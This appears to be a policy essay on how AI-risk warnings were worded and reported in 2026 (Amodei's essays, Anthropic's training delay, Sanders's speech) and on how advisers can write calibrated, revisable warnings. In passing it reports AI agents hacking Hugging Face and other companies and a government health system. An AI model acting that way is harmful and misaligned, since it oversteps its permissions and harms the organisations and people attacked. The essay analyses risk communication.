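| Amodei, September 2026 | None; "could" within 6–12 months | Hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly more later | Presented as a personal worry | The Hugging Face attack; faster AI development | Embedded evaluators, then coordination at home and abroad |
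| Amodei, November 2026 | None; "very small" with the right choices | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Firm belief that safe AI is possible | Mainly his company's experience | Laws based on five principles |
| Sanders, December 2026 | "A real possibility"; also cites Hinton's 10–20% | Extinction; lost jobs, privacy and democracy | Defers to experts | Experts' statements, recent outages and cyberattacks | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI |

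The requests became more specific between 2023 and 2026, but the probabilities did not. A legislator could draft a bill from any of the last three rows, but to judge whether the bill was worth its cost, she would have to rely on someone else's probability, as Sanders relied on Hinton's.

### From a delay to a halt

In his November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. He wrote on social media, in a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), "we've delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values) and to protect its weights from theft. Pretraining would begin in January instead of November, or later if Anthropic was not satisfied by then. Rojas (2026)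 reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models already on sale, and that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it.

The essay also described a separate measure, a pause on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic became better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished this pause from the delay in training, so "pausing" in its headline was accurate. Other reports conflated the two measures or exaggerated both. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) correctly explained in its text that the company had delayed training, but its headline referred to a release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), a report by the Associated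 Press, closely followed the essay.

| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks" | |
| ABC News | "Delays the training of its latest AI model" | "Latest" could suggest a model already in use |
| Nolan | "Hits pause on the release of its next AI model" | A delay in training becomes a pause in release |
| Freedom Bunker | "Halts Next Model" | The time limit disappears |
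| Common Dreams | "Halting development of its most advanced AI models" | One training run becomes all development of the best models |

Common Dreams also changed the reason for the delay, reporting that the company was acting "over fears that humans could lose control of the technology". This has some basis, because Amodei does worry about losing control and better alignment is meant to prevent it. But the sentence makes it sound as though Anthropic had been frightened into stopping. Amodei had said that the delay was not a response to any incident, and in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

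Each change is small, and nobody has shown that one outlet copied another. Not every report made such changes. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* told readers that Amodei was not calling for a halt. But a senator's aide who read only Common Dreams would have believed that a leading AI company had stopped building its most advanced models. She might have wrongly concluded that the company had discovered something terrible, or that the companies were already stopping by themselves and a law could wait.

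Unlike the swine flu memo, Amodei's original message was clear. He stated the stage of training, the length of the delay and the reason for it, but the message was still distorted. The word "pause" may have been hard to avoid because campaigners had used it as their slogan since 2023, and because the essay did announce a pause in something else.

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News reports that METR had recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of progress in 2026 equals about twelve weeks in 2025. The delay therefore holds back more capability than it would have a year before, without giving safety researchers any more time.

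Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company trained three such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of that research for six weeks of the year, and a 90-day wait would do so for about nine months, though older models could still be used. A company that easily manages the 14-day wait will therefore not have shown that it could manage the wait Amodei proposes.

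News coverage also changed the meaning of "national emergency". Sanders had offered an opinion when he said "in my view, AI is a national emergency". The headline of Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, presented this as a legal act. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can declare a national emergency. Governments had made the opposite mistake with the word "pandemic" in 2020.

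Detail from Sanders's sources was also lost. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he quoted Hubinger as saying "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Its account does not include Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of this within a decade. The quotation is more memorable, but the estimate would have given senators a probability and a timeframe.

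### How politicians responded

Politicians in both parties responded to the events of 2026, though often to different parts of them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in early September, before Amodei's first essay. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes Sanders as building a political playbook around human survival and a ban on superintelligence. Gioino calls Sanders's speech a preview of what Democrats plan for 2027, when they will control the Senate.

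A Senate majority doesn't guarantee enough votes for a ban, because Democrats who want mandatory testing may oppose stopping research. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

President Donald Trump gave mixed signals. By 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, he had dismissed the need for AI guardrails, saying the only one required was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. He could sign the accord while rejecting restrictions because it is voluntary and imposes only those the companies have accepted.

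In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI, not about the probability of extinction. But an official who sees Anthropic as an unreliable supplier may also discount its warnings, so an adviser can lose credibility for reasons unrelated to her forecasts.

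The public was more receptive to these warnings than the White House was. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two out of three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the November elections, voters passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres. Sanders presented these votes as a message to Congress about AI, which they may partly be, but people also oppose data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills. A senator can learn from a poll what voters want, but not how dangerous AI is.

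### Whether the warnings serve the companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the rules it wants from the regulators who are supposed to control it. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar complaint about the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let those companies keep out competitors. He also objected that Amodei proposed ways to control AI but none to control the officials who would regulate it.

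A second version of the charge concerns money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, and rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion around then, so the rise added roughly $200 billion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic has sold itself with frightening statements for years and that "the only new thing" was its stock market listing. It also points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts, so outsiders cannot confirm that there was a delay.

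The share price is poor evidence of a motive. Tech Trenches itself notes that an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Rumours had also circulated over the weekend that the company had used AI to find a way of defeating encryption. Anthropic hasn't confirmed them, and some experts think they are exaggerated, but they may have led investors to buy the shares. Nobody can separate the essay's effect on the price from any effect of the index change or the rumours.

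A share prospectus filed on 26 October is better evidence that the delay is real. In it, Anthropic had already told investors that it was postponing the training of a new model by more than a month. It listed this among its business risks because safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. False statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company rescheduled something. The prospectus therefore supports the essay, although both came from Anthropic.

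Anthropic's defenders reply first that its leaders mean what they say. Albergotti (2025), a journalist with long experience of corporate statements, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with regulation. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably not ask for either.

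Sincere warnings can still be wrong, but these don't come only from the companies. Coxon appears to have lost money by speaking, and Hinton and the academics on Sanders's panel don't sell AI models. Given their interests, a minister should rely more on them than on Amodei for evidence that the danger exists, while remembering that they often draw on the companies' published tests.

The companies' interests may instead distort their claims that the risks are manageable. Anthropic benefits if people think AI is dangerous enough to need careful developers, but not if they think it is too dangerous to build. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that the company's employees are sincerely worried but thinks that its continuing to build AI makes the problem look more solvable than it is. If he is right, Amodei's reassurance about making risks "very small" is his most suspect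 statement.

The blogger thezvi supports much of the proposed legislation, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that it can, or how he would find out that it can't. Thezvi suggests that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country, including China, took part, which would show whether he objects to pausing at all or only to pausing alone. Amodei could also make the promise testable by naming in advance a result that would make the company stop.

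Other critics of Anthropic want it to go much further. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day of its stock market debut, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company will struggle to be a credible source when some critics say it exaggerates the danger and others say it is causing it, though criticism from both sides doesn't make its position right.

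Some of the hostility may go back to earlier warnings. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and he thinks this made a backlash inevitable. There was a backlash, but the warnings may not have caused it. The AI industry was also becoming much more valuable in those years, which gave more people a reason to oppose rules whatever the tone of the warnings.

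### Why the wording can't take the credit

Governments did little for three years after a soberly worded, one-sentence warning in 2023. Politicians began to act in 2026, when people spoke bluntly of AI killing all humans. Much else had also changed by then, above all the number of security incidents, so the timing does not establish that the blunter warnings worked, though a campaigner could read it that way.

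KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six events in ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its AI hacked Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports that its models hacked three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta's AI hacks another company during a test |
| 18 September | Google reports that its AI hacked three companies in May |
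| 28 September | Researchers report that AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of a new model over safety concerns |

(The researchers who reported the Canadian case wrote that they "do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although the agents' tactics resembled its agents' earlier behaviour. They kept what they had observed separate from who they thought was responsible, which few of the year's warnings managed.)

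The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's September essay, but also ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face and one day after the last two events on the list. The essay had already been published when Trump dismissed guardrails two weeks before the accord, so it can't by itself explain why he then signed. Hawley's inquiry began before the essay appeared and was explicitly about a security breach.

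The effect of Sanders's speech is also hard to isolate. Major disruptions to air travel, banking and email had occurred in the weeks before it. Sanders also said that Australia's prime minister had blamed an OpenAI agent for hacking the country's health care system, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A senator who became worried in December could have been reacting to any of this, the election results, the encryption rumours or Amodei's essay.

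Incidents and warnings also influence each other. Amodei wrote his September essay partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and journalists gave the essay more attention because readers had heard of the attack. Even if legislators acted because of the essay, they might have ignored the same words in a year without incidents. Sanders made the causes harder to separate by listing the outages with attacks by AI agents and suggesting that they could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". Press accounts of his speech contain no evidence that AI caused the outages, though a listener would probably assume that it had.

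The comparison with 2023 also fails because the models are different. A warning about systems that can barely complete a task alone is less convincing than the same warning about systems that have broken into companies. Legislators who judge the evidence sensibly should respond more strongly in 2026, even to identical wording.

Researchers could measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning legislative staff different versions of the same warning in the same week. Some would read that AI "could kill all humans", others that one researcher puts the chance above 10% within a decade, and others the same estimate with the evidence for it and a specific request. Everyone would have seen the same news, so differences in what they recommended afterwards would come from the text. Researchers could also compare results from a week with a major incident and a week without one.

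## Writing a warning that can be revised

Few of the people who warned about AI between 2023 and 2026 said what evidence would make them withdraw or strengthen the warning. An adviser who warns before anyone knows how severe a danger is should expect to change her assessment, perhaps within months. She can revise it without looking careless if she told the minister at the start what might change and when.

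### What to put in the briefing

The adviser should begin by stating the harm and the period, since the minister can't interpret a probability without them. The World Economic Forum (2021) argues that imprecise warnings are ignored because readers need to picture a threat in detail to understand it. But detail can make a threat seem more likely than it is. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, although the second includes the first. It is safer to define the harm by its size, such as more than 1,000 deaths, and to label any vivid story as an example.

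A warning needs a separate range for severity. When bird flu was spreading in 2006, some scientists said a pandemic was a question of "not if, but when". According to the public health blog Effect Measure (2006), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman objected that some pandemic was bound to come eventually, but one as deadly as that of 1918 was still an "if".

The adviser should present the evidence for and against the danger together, so that an opponent can't surprise the minister with a study the adviser left out. She should also say how good the evidence is, because that determines how much the estimate could change. If experts disagree, she should name them and give their reasons, so that the minister can question them directly and find out whether a study could settle the dispute.

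The briefing should end with the findings that would change the assessment, the decisions that are open now, and a date for review. Without a list of decisions, uncertainty may lead to delay. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in which students imagined being offered a holiday. Those who didn't know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew their result, and would pay a little to postpone the choice. A minister may react the same way, so she needs to know which decisions can't wait. A review date makes it easier for her to accept a temporary measure and obliges the adviser to come back even if nothing has happened.

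### Fischhoff's duty to inform

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argues in Issues in Science and Technology that experts owe decision-makers a candid account of what they do and do not know. He thinks experts often withhold their uncertainty for understandable reasons, each of which decision-makers can help address.

| Why an expert stays silent | What the minister can do |
|---|---|
| Thinks the uncertainty is too obvious to mention, or sees no use for it | Explain how her decision depends on it |
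| Fears that she will misunderstand | Insist that the expert trust her |
| Expects punishment for candour | Defend the expert when opponents exploit an admission |
| Does not know how to express uncertainty | Provide a standard format |

Fischhoff also wants experts to test their messages, at least by asking a few people similar to the audience to paraphrase them. For example, people generally understand the number in a forecast of a "70% chance of rain," but many don't know whether it refers to part of the day, part of the area, or the chance of measurable rain at the weather station. In the United States, it is the last. An adviser who asked an official to paraphrase "a 1% risk from AI" would probably find similar confusion.

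*Communicating scientific uncertainty* (Fischhoff and Davis, 2014) turns this duty into a procedure that starts from the decision. A minister might be waiting for a signal to act, choosing among fixed options, or trying to create a new one. If she is waiting for a signal to restrict an AI model, she needs a precise definition of the signal and an idea of how often it would be wrong. To choose between two testing schemes, she needs the likely results of each, with ranges. To design a new safeguard, she needs to know how an attack would unfold so she can see where to interrupt it.

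For each kind of decision, the experts work out which uncertainties could affect the choice, assess how large they are, and convey them in a form the minister can use. The assessment begins with the variability in the data, which is all that an ordinary confidence interval reflects. The experts then ask whether the study was sound, whether its results apply to this case, and how strong the underlying science is. Finally, they give a credible interval, a range that they believe has a stated probability, such as 95%, of containing the true value.

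The credible interval is often much wider than the confidence interval. Fischhoff and Davis cite an electricity trial in which households used 2.7% less power in a month when weekly postcards told them they were in a study. That reduction was at least as large as the effects other researchers had credited to real energy-saving programmes. Similarly, an expert who uses the 2025 trial of novices to judge how much current models could help a real attacker should give a wider range than the trial's own. The range should probably also be higher, because the models have improved.

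These adjustments depend on judgement, and an overconfident expert will make them too small. Fischhoff suggests checking the ranges against what happens later. Ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time are too narrow if more than 10% of the true values fall outside them.

### Sandman's advice on early warnings

*Obvious or Suspected, Here or Elsewhere, Now or Then* (Sandman, 2003), which advises US health officials, considers a patient who probably has an odd case of chicken pox but might have smallpox. Many people could die if officials wait for the laboratory results, but a needless quarantine would also do harm. Sandman wants officials to tell the public at once, even if they have decided only to wait. They should describe the worst case and the most likely case, explain how sure and how worried they are, and say what would convince them that it was a false alarm. They should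 also list the precautions they rejected and explain why.

Most of this agrees with Fischhoff, and both want experts to report dissent. But Sandman also tries to manage the audience's emotions. He describes a "seesaw", in which an audience tends to take whichever side the official leaves empty. An official who fears an overreaction should therefore stress how terrible the worst case would be, while admitting that it is unlikely, and let the public supply the reassurance. Sandman even considers recommending an option one dislikes so that the public will demand the other, though he admits this raises ethical concerns. An adviser should not try this on a minister, who might accept the recommendation.

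There is also a tension in Sandman's advice about how much alarm to raise. *Explaining and Proclaiming Uncertainty* (Sandman and Lanard, 2011) says that ethical communicators aim for a level of concern that matches their own assessment of the hazard, but a list of 25 recommendations on Sandman's website includes "Err on the alarming side". An adviser can reconcile the two by keeping her estimate unchanged and recommending a more cautious measure.

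Sandman and Lanard's best-supported observation is that listeners miss a caveat given only once. On 24 April 2009 Richard Besser, the acting head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told reporters at length that the advice on H1N1 influenza would probably change, but few if any reported this. Sandman and Lanard conclude that officials must "proclaim" uncertainty by repeating it and by correcting reports that leave it out. In *Pre-Crisis Communication*, Sandman (2013) adds that a warning should mention the possibility that nothing will happen, because a false prediction damages credibility far more than a mistaken warning does.

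Researchers have tested only some of this advice. The trust experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that an adviser should state uncertainty in numbers rather than verbal caveats, but the experiments took place in the UK and excluded emotionally charged topics such as cancer. The 2020 vaccine experiment gave modest support for warning people that news may get worse.

The evidence for the seesaw is mainly Sandman's experience as a consultant. He reports, for example, that when a US regulation forced companies to describe their worst possible accidents to their neighbours, the most common reaction was relief, but he had no comparison group. No one seems to have tested a complete briefing of the kind described here on ministers either. The 2019 review reported no known systematic research on how admitting gaps in knowledge affects decisions, and *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty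 in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), calls for further tests with decision-makers.

### Trigger points

Many ministers would rather hear "safe" or "not safe" than a probability. EFSA says that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, so advisers can give a plain answer if the decision-maker defines that level beforehand. Policymakers can prepare for future evidence in the same way by agreeing on trigger points, which are observations that would lead them to strengthen or relax their response.

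The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the UK's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London from flooding, works this way. Officials monitor the sea level, the condition of the flood walls and other indicators, and bring decisions forward or put them back as these change. In 2023, after a ten-year review, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

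A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen by 90 centimetres, and replacing it takes 25 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work must start when the rise reaches 65 centimetres. If the rate doubles just as work starts, the builders will finish 12.5 years too late.

AI leaves much less time. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a government needs eight months to prepare, the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. At that point the model will still look fairly harmless, and critics will call the response premature.

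Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each already defined capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects that these policies concentrate on prevention and don't prepare for a coordinated response if it fails. He proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had committed. A company that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond.

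Agreeing on a trigger can help even when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the threshold lay. Accepting a somewhat arbitrary line may therefore work better than continuing to argue about where the true one lies.

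But people can miss a trigger if the danger comes by a route that nobody listed. Mengesha gives the example of a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures, which a company might overlook if it tests for cyber and biological dangers separately. Monitoring is also reduced to occasional check-ins when the money runs out.

Developers can game a trigger by choosing an easier test or running it late. Bonds could make this worse, because a company that will lose money when the trigger is met has more reason to avoid detecting it. Someone other than the company should therefore run the tests. A company can also change the rule. According to Mengesha, Anthropic has said it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them.

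None of these problems has a complete solution. A fixed review date at least makes somebody look at the evidence when no trigger has been met. The adviser should also agree on an observation that would justify scaling back the response. Otherwise, a temporary measure may stay in place because nobody knows when to end it.

### Downgrading and retracting a warning

In May 2011, a severe outbreak of *E. coli* food poisoning began in Germany. On 26 May, a laboratory in Hamburg announced that it had found the bacteria on Spanish cucumbers and that these were probably the source. Further tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain. Officials later traced the outbreak to sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony. By 21 July, there had been 4,075 cases and 50 deaths. barfblog's *German science type* (2012) reports the Spanish environment minister's estimate that the mistake cost Spanish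 farmers €51 million.

The laboratory had good reason to warn people, but it was too confident. It could have said, "We have found *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain. We don't yet know whether it is the strain that is making people ill, and we expect to know within a week. Until then, please don't eat them." Spanish farmers would still have lost sales, but this warning would have protected shoppers just as well, and the later result would have answered an open question instead of embarrassing the laboratory.

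Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment had stated on its website on 26 May that nothing yet linked the cucumbers to the outbreak. But it issued no press release, and officials and the major media missed the statement. A correction has to reach the people who heard the original warning, which takes work. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* points out that nobody can remove an incorrect message from the public record.

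In a good retraction, the adviser repeats the original warning, identifies the part that was wrong, gives the new evidence and tells people what to do now. The adviser should withdraw only what the evidence has undermined. Clearing the cucumbers did not show that other raw vegetables were safe, because the source was still unknown.

The adviser should also explain why the assessment changed. The estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 fell because astronomers had made more observations, not because the warning had been a mistake. In other cases the estimate falls because a precaution worked, and the minister must not take the lower estimate as a reason to drop the precaution. If the adviser made a mistake, Sandman recommends that she be the first to criticise it. He also advises officials not to rush to declare an emergency over. This is sensible while the evidence is mixed, but an adviser who keeps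 an old estimate after the evidence has weakened is overstating the risk.

### A public record of warnings

Most readers can't tell whether the events a source gives a 10% chance actually happen about 10% of the time. Fischhoff contrasts foreign policy experts, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found generally overconfident, with American weather forecasters. When these forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Researchers could discover this difference only because they had many dated forecasts to compare with events.

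Suppose an agency has given 40 separate warnings, each of a 10% chance of harm. About four of the harms should have occurred. If none did, a reader has good reason to think the agency exaggerates, because there would be only about a 1.5% chance of that result if its estimates were accurate. With five warnings, the chance of seeing no harms would be 59%, so the reader would learn almost nothing. No source will ever have enough cases of rare catastrophes to be judged on those alone, so its record should include forecasts of smaller and nearer events, such as next year's test results.

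Each entry should contain the original wording, the date, the probability, the deadline, every revision and any precautions people took, since a successful precaution can make a good warning look false. The agency should also record harms it failed to warn about. Otherwise it could improve its record by warning only when it was nearly certain. Without such a record, critics and supporters will each remember the warnings that best support their view of the agency.

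### One briefing in three versions

The following briefings to a minister, written as if in December 2026, are about AI assistance to novices in biology. The results of the 2025 trial are real, but the specialists, their estimates and the costs are invented. The alarmist version comes first.

| Alarmist briefing | Comment |
|---|---|
| "Experts warn that AI could soon put biological weapons in anyone's hands." | No probability or deadline. "Anyone" includes people who could never obtain the materials. |
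| "An engineered pandemic could kill millions." | True, but the minister may take the worst case for the likeliest one. |
| "In a recent trial, 69% of novices with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it." | Accurate but selective. The difference could be due to chance, and the AI group did slightly worse on the main measure. |
| "Today's models are far stronger, and their developers admit that they cannot rule out a catastrophe." | The models have improved, but "cannot rule out" gives no probability. |
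| "No serious scientist doubts where this is heading." | False, and the minister will lose trust in the adviser when she meets one who does. |
| "The government must ban these models before it is too late." | No costs, alternatives or review date, and no finding that would lead the adviser to withdraw the advice. |

An adviser could write the reassuring version from the same evidence.

| Falsely reassuring briefing | Comment |
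|---|---|
| "The evidence does not support fears that AI will help novices make biological weapons." | Treats a weak test as a refutation. |
| "In a controlled trial, novices with AI did no better than those without it." | True of the main measure, but the trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help. |
| "We know of no attack in which AI made the difference." | Even a dangerous model might go years without one. |
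| "Developers have added strong safeguards." | No failure rate, and no mention of whether anyone tried to break them. |
| "Experts consider the risk remote." | Leaves out the severity, as British ministers did with BSE, and gives no number. |
| "No action is necessary at present, and we will keep the matter under review." | No date and no trigger, so nobody has to look again. |

The calibrated version is longer, mainly because the adviser has to explain what she doesn't know.

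| Calibrated briefing | Comment |
|---|---|
| "This briefing concerns the chance that, by the end of 2027, a person without laboratory training will use AI to make a virus that kills more than 1,000 people." | Anyone can check later whether this happened. |
| "Our six specialists' estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500." | A range, because nobody can defend a single figure. |
| "Deaths could range from just over 1,000 to several million, depending mostly on how easily the virus spread." | Gives the severity separately and explains why it is uncertain. |
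| "In a 2025 trial, 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core laboratory tasks, so AI did not make this work easy." | Puts the main result first, including the evidence against the danger. |
| "But the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their chances, and we know of no repeat with current models." | Prevents the minister from taking the result as proof of safety. |
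| "The estimates therefore rest mostly on judgement and could change a great deal." | States the confidence without a label such as "low". |
| "The two lowest come from specialists who think that novices could not obtain the materials." | Gives the reason for the disagreement, which a laboratory trial would not settle. |
| "You could fund a trial of 600 novices with current models, which would report in six months." | A decision that is open now and would reduce the uncertainty. |
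| "Until then, you could limit detailed help with virus work to approved laboratories, at a cost of $5 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 10,000." | Assumes that the limit would halve the risk and that an attack would kill 10,000 people on average, with each life valued at $10 million. |
| "Four of the six specialists put the chance above that." | Relates the estimates to the decision and leaves the choice to the minister. |
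| "If the trial finds that AI at least doubles novices' success at a typical task, we will recommend extending the limit, and if it rules out an increase of more than half, we will recommend ending it." | Triggers in both directions. A result in between would need a new judgement. |
| "We will review this advice on 30 June 2027, whatever has happened by then." | The review takes place even if the trial is late or nobody funds it. |

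The minister's office will probably reduce any of these warnings to a single sentence for the press, so the adviser should supply that sentence herself. She could write, "AI did not make this work easy for novices in 2025, we don't know whether today's models do, and we expect to know more by June."
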